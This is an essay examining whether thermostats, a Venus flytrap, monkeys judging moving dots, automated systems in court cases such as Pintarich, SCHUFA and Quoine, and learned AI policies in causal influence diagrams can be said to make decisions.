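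The designed controller might even come close to deciding in the full sense. Suppose the building is slightly too cold and fuel is expensive, so the controller compares dealers for an hour before it orders. If a cheaper offer would change what it does during that hour but not afterwards, we could predict its behaviour well by treating it as undecided until it orders and decided from then on. By Dennett's standard, it would be hard to deny that it had made up its mind. Dretske would say that the engineers had settled in advance how much warmth was worth, and that the controller only calculated what to do given that value.

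Suppose a very simple device has a thermometer and a heating switch, which it at first turns on and off at random. Any switching that brings the reading closer to 20 °C becomes more likely, and within a day the device reliably turns the heating on when the room is cold. Its makers then disable the learning. The device appears to meet Dretske's conditions for belief, because its inner state came to control the heating through learning, and did so because the state indicated cold. Yet it now does exactly what a shop-bought thermostat does, and it seems odd to credit it with a belief that the thermostat lacks.

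Butlin also thinks the conditions are too broad, since a program that has learned to label photographs would satisfy them without pursuing any goal. Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because *Explaining Behavior* mentions artificial networks that learn.

If the makers leave the simple device's learning on, it can recover from a wiring mistake. When the electrician wires the shop thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, it keeps cooling a cold room. The learning device does the same at first, but then stops, and eventually it runs the air conditioner only when the room is too hot. "It wants the room at 20 °C and will find out how to get it there" is now a useful prediction, which the wiring alone would not have suggested. So the appeal of Dretske's view may come less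 from a system's past learning than from its ability to keep learning, and Dennett can accept that without caring about the system's history. Even then, the device has learned only how to reach 20 °C, a temperature its makers chose.

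## A Venus flytrap and a monkey judging moving dots

Biologists use "decision" for both animals and organisms without brains. TerraDaily's news report *Hunting secrets of the Venus flytrap* (January 2016) describes research into how these plants "decide when to keep their traps shut". Neuroscientists use the same word for what happens in a monkey's brain when it judges which way some dots are moving. If the word means the same thing in both cases, something can decide without a mind, and perhaps the depth-fused mine does too.

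### A plant that counts touches

The Venus flytrap grows in poor soil and gets some of its nutrients from insects. Each trap is a leaf tip with two lobes, and each lobe has about three sensitive hairs. When an insect bends a hair, an electrical signal spreads across the trap. One signal usually has no visible effect, but if another follows within about 20 or 30 seconds, the trap snaps shut.

Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues (2016), in *The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials to Induce Sodium Uptake*, investigated what later signals do. They attached electrodes to traps that had caught crickets and recorded an average of 63 signals in the first hour, as the crickets struggled. To imitate a struggling cricket, they then touched the hairs of other traps up to 60 times, twice in quick succession to close the trap and then once a minute. Four hours after the first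 touch, they measured how active certain genes were.

| Signals | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | The trap stays open |
| 2 in quick succession | The trap shuts, and signalling by a touch hormone, jasmonic acid, begins |
| About 5 | Genes for digestive enzymes and for absorbing sodium become clearly more active |
| Up to 60 | The sodium gene becomes up to 60 times as active |

To check that the hormone links the touches to digestion, Böhm and colleagues sprayed some traps with a chemical that blocks it. Even 60 signals then had no significant effect on the genes, and the traps later reopened. When they sprayed the active form of the hormone on untouched traps, the traps slowly closed and produced digestive fluid.

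The two-signal rule has exceptions. *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation to trigger Venus flytrap closure* reports that one touch is sometimes enough. *Biological computation* reports that small traps have a lower electrical threshold than large ones.

In the functional sense of "decision", the flytrap is much like a mine that counts ships. Both count, and respond differently once the count reaches a threshold. *How (not) to Talk to a Plant* analyses the flytrap with automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines that move between a few states, and the same theory would describe the mine. The plant loses its count after half a minute and has several thresholds instead of one, but engineers could easily build a mine with both features.

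When a flytrap closes on an insect, the insect struggles and touches the hairs again and again, while a trap that has shut on nothing gets no more signals and reopens. Closing therefore lets the plant test whether to start digestion, which takes more resources because the enzymes contain a lot of nitrogen. As with a thermostat, the plant's output affects its later input. A mine can't use its output to test for a ship, because exploding destroys it.

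The plant's response also benefits the plant, whereas a mine gains nothing by sinking the third ship instead of the first, and its counter serves the navy that laid it. The flytrap's thresholds presumably evolved because plants that wasted less energy on raindrops and debris left more offspring, so its response has a purpose that nobody gave it. On Dretske's account, the plant still wouldn't have reasons of its own, because it didn't learn this response.

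Serving the organism isn't enough to make a response a decision. Sweating helps a person who is too hot, but people don't decide to sweat. Böhm and colleagues write that two signals "are judged sufficient" to close the trap, and they explain the thresholds by comparing the resources digestion uses with the value of a meal. That comparison may explain why the thresholds evolved, but nothing in the trap represents either quantity. In the team's experiments, traps with no insect inside prepared for digestion.

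### A monkey that judges moving dots

The standard experiment on simple decisions in monkeys uses a patch of moving dots. Some dots move together, for example to the left, while the rest jump about at random. The monkey looks at one of two targets to show which way it thinks the dots are moving, and gets a drink if it is right. Researchers make the task harder by reducing the proportion of dots that move together.

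In *Response of Neurons in the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman and Shadlen (2002) let two monkeys answer whenever they were ready and recorded from 54 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) as they did so. LIP is a region towards the back of the brain that is active when a monkey plans an eye movement. Each of these neurons responds most when the monkey is about to look at a particular place, and the researchers put one of the two targets there.

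When 51.2 per cent of the dots moved together, the monkeys were almost always right and took a little over 0.4 seconds to answer. When 3.2 per cent moved together, they took about 0.8 seconds and were wrong in about a third of trials. They had little reason to hurry on the easy trials, because they got no drink until at least 0.8 seconds after the dots appeared, however fast they answered.

The neurons' activity followed the same pattern. When a monkey was going to choose the target in a neuron's preferred place, the neuron fired faster and faster while the monkey watched. Roitman and Shadlen found that the firing rate rose about four times as fast with the strongest motion as with no overall motion. But just before the eyes moved, the rate reached the same level whether the motion was strong or weak. In their review *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, Gold and Shadlen (2007) report that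 the neurons reach this level about 70 milliseconds before the eye movement, and suggest that the decision ends then.

They define a decision as "a deliberative process that results in the commitment to a categorical proposition". They compare this to a jury, which takes time to weigh the evidence and then gives a verdict. "Deliberative" here means that the process can combine information from several sources over time, including what the animal expected beforehand and what it stands to gain. The process doesn't have to be calm or even rational.

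This definition is closer to deciding *that* something is true than to deciding what to do, since a proposition is a claim such as "the dots are moving left". But Gold and Shadlen add that when an action has to follow, the decision may be best understood as an intention to pursue that action, which is much closer to Mele's account. Shadlen and Kiani's later definition, in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition* (2013), covers both a proposition and a plan of action. It also requires the process to be free from the immediate demands of sensing and acting, which rules out a reflex.

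### Adding up evidence to a threshold

Many neuroscientists think LIP activity reflects a running total of evidence. The mathematics comes from a statistical procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, which Gold and Shadlen illustrate with coins. In a slightly simpler version of their example, a bag contains two coins. One lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other lands tails 60 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it until she is confident which coin it is.

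Each head is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if she has the heads coin, so it multiplies the odds in favour of that coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Adding is easier than multiplying, so the test uses logarithms. Each head adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, to a running total, and each tail subtracts the same amount.

If she is willing to be wrong 5 per cent of the time, she needs odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The total must reach ln 19, or about 2.94, in either direction. Since 2.94 ÷ 0.405 is about 7.3, she should stop as soon as either side leads by eight, however many tosses that takes. No other procedure achieves the same error rate with fewer tosses on average.

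Now suppose she always stops at a lead of eight, but some coins are more biased than others. The monkey is in roughly this situation because it doesn't know in advance how strong the motion will be.

| Chance that each sample favours the right answer | Average number of samples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | almost none |
| 70% | 20 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 37 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 64 | no right answer |

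With one fixed threshold, answers are therefore fast and accurate when the evidence is strong, but slow and unreliable when it is weak, as the monkeys' answers were. The threshold also produces an answer when there is no evidence, because chance eventually puts one side eight ahead. Roitman and Shadlen included trials in which no dots moved together. The monkeys still chose a target, like the shopper picking one of several identical soup cans, and the neurons for the chosen target became more active.

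A mine with a simple threshold explodes if a single reading is high enough. The sequential test can reach a reliable answer from readings that are each weak, but it has to keep a running total and wait for more.

### Do these neurons make the decision?

Silencing LIP neurons had little effect on how well monkeys judged the dots, even though the neurons' activity looks much like a running total that triggers a decision when it reaches a threshold. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) used a drug to silence neurons temporarily in two monkeys. Silencing an area that detects motion reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of the dots by 68.5 per cent, while silencing LIP reduced it by only 3.7 per cent, which could easily have been chance.

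This was surprising because LIP activity had predicted the monkeys' choices much better than activity in the motion area. The drug did have an effect in a different task, where the monkeys could look at either of two targets and chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area less often. Katz and colleagues concluded that activity can closely track a decision without being needed to make it.

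Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) had already found some evidence to the contrary. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, they reported that electrically stimulating LIP neurons biased monkeys' choices. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) later silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP as Katz and colleagues had, and reported the results in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*. In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often. In most sessions the bias had nearly disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent.

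Jeurissen and colleagues infer that other parts of the brain took over. If so, LIP normally contributes to the decision, but the monkey can decide without it. This seems the best explanation of both sets of results, although it is not yet clear which parts take over or how.

The most recent experiment separates the end of a decision from its content. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained two monkeys to look at a blue target when they had seen enough of the dots. This made the dots disappear but didn't reveal the monkeys' answer, which they gave later by looking at one of two red targets. The researchers recorded from 3,566 LIP neurons and found that largely separate groups represented when the monkey would stop and what it would choose, but changes in choice-related activity predicted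 later changes in stopping-related activity.

The same evidence helped determine both what these monkeys chose and when they stopped looking. In the depth-fused mine, the two are completely separate. Its timing varies only with how fast it sinks, not with the time needed to evaluate evidence.

If someone jammed the mine's piston, the mine would never explode at its set depth, because it has no other way of responding to pressure. By contrast, when researchers silenced part of a monkey's brain, the monkey was soon doing the task nearly as well as before, so its decision is unlikely to be simply one group of neurons crossing a threshold.

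### Changes of mind

The sequential test ends when the total reaches the threshold, but people sometimes reconsider after that. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) asked three people to judge moving dots by pushing a handle towards a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. The hand usually went straight to one target, but occasionally it started towards one and then curved to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake.

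People could improve their answers without seeing anything more because, Resulaj and colleagues explain, the brain takes time to process what the eyes have seen and to start a movement. In this experiment the delay was 300 to 400 milliseconds, so the last few dots arrived too late to affect the first choice. In the model that best fitted the results, the brain goes on adding up this late evidence after the first choice. If the total moves far enough the other way to reach a second threshold before a deadline, the person changes her mind.

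Late evidence can't be the whole explanation, because people also change their minds when there is none to use. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found this in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, mostly when people had been slow to make the first choice. Monkeys seem to change their minds too. Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) detected such changes from activity at the front of monkeys' brains in *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind on Single Trials*.

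The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021) accordingly treats a decision as a provisional commitment, which the decision-maker can change and may never act on. But some actions can't be changed once they have started. Resulaj and colleagues give the example of an eye movement, which is too fast to redirect, so a monkey that realizes its mistake halfway to the target can't correct it. The mine's explosion is irreversible in the same way. But the monkey could have changed its mind before its eyes moved, whereas the mine had no earlier commitment to revise.

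### The argument from shared mathematics

Someone could argue that the mine decides in the same way as the monkey. A quantity builds up in the monkey's brain until it reaches a threshold and the monkey moves its eyes, just as pressure builds up on the sinking mine until it reaches a threshold and the mine explodes. If the first process is a decision, it seems arbitrary to deny that the second is.

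The two processes have less in common than this suggests. A depth fuse responds only to the present pressure and doesn't add anything up, so it would release just as readily if someone lowered it to 30 metres in an instant. Exploding also has no rival answer, so no reading could count against it.

But a different mine could share the mathematics. Suppose it takes a series of brief sound samples from a passing ship, each of which is 1.5 times as likely to come from a warship as from a fishing boat, or the reverse. It explodes when the samples favouring a warship are eight ahead and switches itself off when those favouring a fishing boat are eight ahead, so the table of coin tosses describes it exactly.

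The same kind of mathematics also describes things that clearly don't decide, so sharing it can't be enough to make something a decision-maker. Gold and Shadlen compare the running total of evidence to a tiny particle in water, which molecules knock about at random. If the particle drifts between two glass plates, it will eventually touch one of them. The mathematics gives the chance that it will touch the left plate first and the average time it will take.

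The particle's movements aren't evidence about anything. Gold and Shadlen note that a hair found at a crime scene is evidence only if it bears on a hypothesis, such as that a certain person was there. Activity in the monkey's motion area is evidence in this sense, because the monkey is trying to find out which way the dots are going. The listening mine's samples are evidence too, but they bear on a question that its crew wanted answered. The depth-fused mine's crew had no such question, because they wanted an explosion at 30 metres and not information about the depth.

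The mathematics also doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Raising the lead from eight to twelve would cut wrong answers from 3.8 to 0.8 per cent but increase the average number of samples from 37 to 59. Whether that is worth it depends on how much mistakes and delays matter. One of Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys answered too quickly at first, then over several weeks took longer over weak motion and became more accurate. Two of Resulaj and colleagues' participants made fewer mistakes and changed their minds less often when asked to slow down, and the same model fitted their results with higher thresholds.

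Rewards also affect the monkey's choices. In *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making in Lateral Intraparietal Cortex*, Rorie, Gao and colleagues (2010) biased monkeys' judgements of the dots by offering a larger reward for one direction than for the other. The monkey passes the weighing test because it balances what it sees against the reward it might get. It probably passes the adaptation test too, because it learned the whole task from the drinks it earned. Engineers could build a listening mine that raised its threshold when mistakes were more serious, but they would have to define what made a mistake serious.

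The ability to revise a choice is less distinctive. A flytrap that closes on nothing reopens, which is a kind of revision, and a listening mine could have a short delay in which new samples could cancel the explosion. Such a mine would have everything in the model of Resulaj and colleagues, including the second threshold. It would be making fairly sophisticated decisions in the functional sense, though only its crew would have a reason to want a warship sunk.

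It is harder to say whether the monkey decides in the full sense. It seems to start out unsettled about where to look and then form an intention to look at one target. But a well-trained monkey may have settled long ago that it will look whichever way the dots are going, which would leave only a factual question on each trial, as it did for the CAPTOR mine classifying a sound. The trials without overall motion don't show which account is right, since a running total would reach its threshold by chance even then. Better evidence is that the monkey had to work out what to do with the dots in the first weeks of training, and that it can change how long it watches. These facts make it reasonable to credit the monkey with intentions, whatever mathematics its neurons follow.

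The monkey fails the answerability test, just as the mine does. Nobody can ask it why it looked left, and it owes nobody an explanation when it chooses wrongly and misses a drink. If the monkey does decide, then answerability isn't necessary for deciding, though it may still be necessary for deserving blame for a decision.

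## A tax letter and a credit score: when courts call a computer's output a decision

A person who is denied a loan or a tax concession because of a computer's output may go to court, and the judges may have to rule on whether the output was a decision. Courts in Australia, the European Union and Singapore have handled such disputes in quite different ways.

### A letter that nobody read before it went out

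In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich, an Australian businessman, owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the official handling the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, the office wanted Pintarich to pay the tax itself in full while it considered waiving the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so he could take it to his bank.

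Celantano typed some details into a computer system that produced letters from templates, and he didn't read the letter before it went out on 8 December. It stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, and that this "payout figure" included an estimated amount of interest. Celantano later testified that he hadn't expected the sentence about interest and couldn't explain how it got there. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him he still owed nearly all the interest.

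Both sides accepted that if the office had already decided in December 2014 to waive the rest of the interest, it could not decide the matter again. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one for the tax office. All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much.

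The majority's test comes close to the full sense of "decision", but it also requires an outward act. On Mele's account, a man who makes up his mind to unlock a door has decided, even if he tells nobody and the key breaks. Under the majority's test, a tax official who makes up her mind and puts the file back in a drawer has not yet made a decision.

The majority took the test from a case about a refugee tribunal, and accepted that it may not suit every issue. They discussed a dispute in which two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. Another court had held that when the local council granted one application, it also decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone at the council had considered refusing it.

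Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would regard it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail this test, but this letter passed, coming from the official in charge of the request. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a letter they had sent by saying it differed from what they had thought.

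Kerr seems right about the danger. People usually insist that a decision needs a mind because they want to keep responsibility with the humans behind a machine. In this case, the same requirement released the tax office from its own letter. The majority replied that such mix-ups would be rare, and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that its letter did not reflect a conclusion. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a commentary on the case, notes that the majority found no decision even though they read the letter as agreeing to accept the lump sum in full discharge of the debt.

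The computer hardly mattered in this case. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking. The ruling therefore gives little guidance about a system that handles applications with no official involved. If the majority's test applied to such a system without exception, nobody would have decided any of those applications.

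Australia's parliament has dealt with some of those cases by statute. Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which allows a computer program to make decisions that count as the agency's own. Later reforms were partly a response to Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments, many of which people did not owe. In 2023 a royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal information in programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, or that do something closely related to making such decisions. In both laws, Parliament describes programs as making decisions without mentioning a mental process.

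### A score that settles whether a bank lends

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It groups people with similar characteristics and predicts that each person will behave as others in the group have. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. The company told her her score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

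The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

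The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) never defines "decision". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the word is broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. Because lenders drew strongly on the score, the CJEU concluded that it significantly affected OQ and that producing it was already a decision under Article 22.

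The judges also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She could demand an explanation from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Each company could send her to the other, and she would lose the protection that Article 22 is meant to provide.

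A commentary by Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum on constitutional law, questions whether a score is clearly a decision, and notes that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders use the score. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One rejects everyone below a certain number, while loan officers at the other glance at the score and then spend an hour on the applicant's payslips. By the CJEU's reasoning, producing the score is a decision in the first case and probably not in the second, although SCHUFA's computer did the same thing in both. This makes sense if "decision" refers to the point at which an applicant's chances are settled, rather than to an event inside the computer.

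The score looks more like an answer to a factual question, how likely OQ is to repay, than a decision in the full sense, which would settle what to do. It resembles the CAPTOR mine's classification of a sound as a submarine. A bank that always refuses people below a certain score settled what to do beforehand, as the mine's crew did, and needs only the score to apply its rule.

The score does better than the depth fuse on some of the six tests. It can take many values, and it separates people who are likely to repay from people who aren't, though not perfectly. It also weighs factors, at least in the thin sense of adding them up. Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms* describes the system that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026, which awards points for 12 criteria instead of using about 250 pieces of data. Missed payments count most heavily against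 a person. But SCHUFA chose those criteria, and the calculation has no goal of its own. The score also fails the adaptation test, because the same data would produce the same score even if every bank in Germany ignored it.

Later rulings have mostly been about answerability. In *Explaining Credit Scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer describe an Austrian case in which a phone company declined to extend a woman's contract because of an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU ruled on the case in February 2025. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court required a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough for the woman to understand which of her data the firm had used and how.

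That left open how much detail a company has to give. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) discusses four German cases on whether and how fully SCHUFA must explain how its scores arise. In October 2026 Germany's top civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and sent all four cases back to a court in Dresden (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data.

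Regulators have enforced Article 22 as well. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited another credit agency, KSV1870, from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions without consent. The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low customer ratings or whom its system suspected of fraud. Uber has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber could not have argued, as SCHUFA did, that another company made the decision.

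### Trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies, and its own program placed most of the orders that kept the market going. On 13 April 2017 the company changed some passwords but forgot to update that program to match, so it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing orders dwindled. The exchange's software then calculated that two traders who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and began buying ether for them at the best price available.

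By then the best price came from a trading company called B2C2, whose program normally calculated its price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of the program, had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

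Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the two buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, such a mistake can undo a contract if the other side knew about it, or in some circumstances should have known. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through, and its program had no knowledge of any mistake.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided by four to one that the trades should stand. The majority thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about any term of the contract, which was nearly enough to settle the argument. They also considered whose knowledge would count. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Because it could do only what its programmer had set it to do, the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind.

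The majority asked whether Boonen had written the program when he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. Neither was true. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority added that a programmer can't rely on his earlier innocence if he discovers before a trade that others are making a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it.

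The trial judge had compared the program with a kitchen blender. The intention behind a blender's operation is that of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. But the person who starts trading software may know little about what it will do, so the judge looked to the programmer instead. He left open what courts should do about a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

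Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that this method leaves out the state of the market at the time, which would usually be central to whether a trader knew that something had gone wrong. Boonen could hardly have foreseen this breakdown when he wrote the program. Mance, who wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2 itself recognised that something had gone wrong when it saw the trades the next morning, and it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

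The disagreement recalls the spring gun cases, where judges objected that a device gives no one the chance to look and hold back. The majority's answer works better for the exchange than it would for a gun in a farmhouse, because everyone trading there had agreed to deals that no person would review. Quoine's terms also described completed trades as irreversible. Mance's test still seems closer to how people judge one another's knowledge, although it relies on an imagined trader.

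The judges used determinism to trace the trades back to Boonen, which differs from its use in arguments about free will. But a program that has learned from examples can also give the same output for the same input, even though nobody wrote the rules it follows. The programmer's state of mind is informative because he understood what the program would do, and determinism alone doesn't guarantee that understanding.

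### Three verdicts on one mine

These courts' reasoning can be applied to the depth-fused mine, though none of them was thinking about weapons. Suppose a sailor means to set the fuse for 60 metres but sets it for 30. The charge explodes at 30 metres, beside a friendly submarine that nobody knew was there.

| Approach | Was there a decision that the charge should explode at 30 metres? | What a court would examine |
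|---|---|---|
| A decision needs a mind | No, because the sailor had concluded that it should explode at 60 | What the sailor concluded |
| A decision is whatever determines the effect on a person | Yes, the release of the fuse | What settled the fate of the submarine's crew |
| The relevant mind is the programmer's | The approach leaves this open | What the sailor knew when setting the fuse, and afterwards |

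Under the Australian majority's approach, the sailor is like Celantano, who typed in details and got a letter he didn't intend. If the sailor had set the fuse correctly, there would have been a decision, but it would have come before the drop, not at the blast. Kerr would probably call setting the fuse for 30 metres a decision anyway, since anyone who saw the setting would take it for one.

Article 22 could not apply to a depth fuse, which processes no personal data. But if a decision is whatever determines the effect on a person, the fuse's action qualifies more clearly than a credit score does, because a bank can occasionally lend to someone with a low score, but nobody can intervene once the piston moves. The sailor's setting also determined what happened, so under this definition there may be two decisions where the Australian majority would find none.

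Under the Singapore approach, by contrast, the sailor's knowledge matters. The sailor takes the programmer's place because the depth setting, not the factory's design, made the charge explode at 30 metres. The sailor did not know the submarine was there, and so had no guilty knowledge. Spotting the submarine after the drop would have changed little, because the crew could no longer stop the charge, whereas Boonen could have switched his program off.

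To some extent, "decision" has no single meaning. The Australian majority used something like the full sense, and the CJEU used something like the functional sense with a significant effect added. But the courts were also answering different questions. The Australian court had to determine whether an official had already used a legal power, and the CJEU had to determine in the SCHUFA case which company owed OQ the protection of Article 22. The Singapore judges had to determine what B2C2 knew, and did not need to rule on whether its program had made a decision.

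The courts in these cases seem mainly concerned with who must answer for an outcome. The clearest evidence is that the CJEU reasons partly from the gap in legal protection that would open up if a score were not a decision. That is a sensible way to interpret a law, but it would be a poor way to find out what happens inside a computer, because people's need for protection is not evidence of how the computer works.

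Pintarich's case fits this explanation less well. The majority accepted that their ruling might seem unfair to him, yet they still held that whether there was a decision depended on what had gone on in Celantano's mind. If they had cared only about who should answer for the letter, they could have agreed with Kerr.

But the law has other ways to hold people to what they have written. On appeal, Pintarich tried to argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that the tax office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. All three judges refused to consider these arguments because he had raised them too late. If he had raised them in time and won, the office would have had to honour the letter even though, on the majority's view, nobody had decided to waive the interest. Likewise, a navy could owe compensation to the crew of the friendly submarine even if nobody had decided that the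 charge should explode at 30 metres.

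## A learned computer policy: would the system act otherwise if its actions had other effects?

The judges in Singapore could consider Maxime Boonen's state of mind because he had written the rules of B2C2's trading program. In AI research, a policy is a rule that maps what a system senses to what it does, and many programs now learn theirs by trial and error. If nobody wrote the policy, no programmer's intentions explain why it produces one output rather than another, so it is less clear who decided on that output, if anyone did.

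Some of these researchers have looked for a formal way to tell a decision from a mere event. Their most useful proposal is to run the adaptation test as an experiment, by changing the effects of a system's actions and seeing whether the system starts to act differently.

### Drawing a decision

A causal diagram has a node for each thing that can vary and an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a burglar alarm. Arrows run from a burglar and a small earthquake to the alarm, because either can set it off, and from the alarm to a call from the security company, because the alarm may prompt one. The arrows show what would happen if someone interfered. For example, setting off the alarm by hand could prompt a call but wouldn't cause a burglary.

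Every node in this diagram is a chance node, meaning that its value depends probabilistically on its causes. An influence diagram also has decision nodes, which represent an agent's choices, and utility nodes, which represent as numbers how well things turn out by the agent's standards. In another of the paper's examples, a program recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision, the person's fitness is the utility, and physical activity is a chance node that affects fitness. The program can't measure activity, but it can read a step counter. An arrow from the step count to the recommendation shows that the program can use the count when making its recommendation.

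The modeller supplies probabilities for every node except the decision. For the decision node, a policy gives a recommendation for each step count, and the best policy is the one with the highest average utility.

Everitt and colleagues compare the plain causal diagram to Dennett's physical stance and the influence diagram to his intentional stance. This lets the modeller put decision nodes almost anywhere. Someone could draw the release of a depth fuse as a decision, with damage to a submarine as its utility, and the notation would not show that this was a mistake.

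### Changing what actions bring about

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets out an experiment for finding where the decision nodes belong. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block it perfectly, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

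The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse can head left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the other side. If it heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

| Chance of slipping | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
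|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 30% | 70% |

If the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, it does better to head left and count on slipping. A mouse that turned right only out of habit would keep turning right.

The experimenter has to let the mouse discover the change, for instance by keeping the floor more slippery over many rounds. A single unexpected slip after the mouse has settled on a policy would not test whether the policy adapts. In the diagram, each node has a companion node for the rule that governs it, such as the chance of slipping. An arrow from that rule to the mouse's policy means that the policy changed in response to a change in the rule.

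A change in policy might still have some other cause, so Kenton and colleagues also disconnect the action from its effects. Suppose the mouse always ended up in the same square whichever way it headed. If it had been choosing its direction to get cheese, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. They use a similar test to identify the mouse's goal. If its position didn't affect whether it got cheese, the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice was. This shows that its position is only a means of getting the cheese, which is the utility.

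The same reasoning can separate an aim from a side effect. *Agent Incentives* (2021) describes a system that displays either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect a user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks. If the system would choose the same posts however the user's opinions responded to them, any change in opinion is a side effect. If a different response would lead it to choose different posts, it is influencing opinions to get clicks.

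Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure produces the right diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and learn of every change. Real animals and people don't meet these two assumptions. The procedure can also merge agents that share a utility, so a ship's crew who all want to sink the same submarine might appear in the diagram as a single decision-maker.

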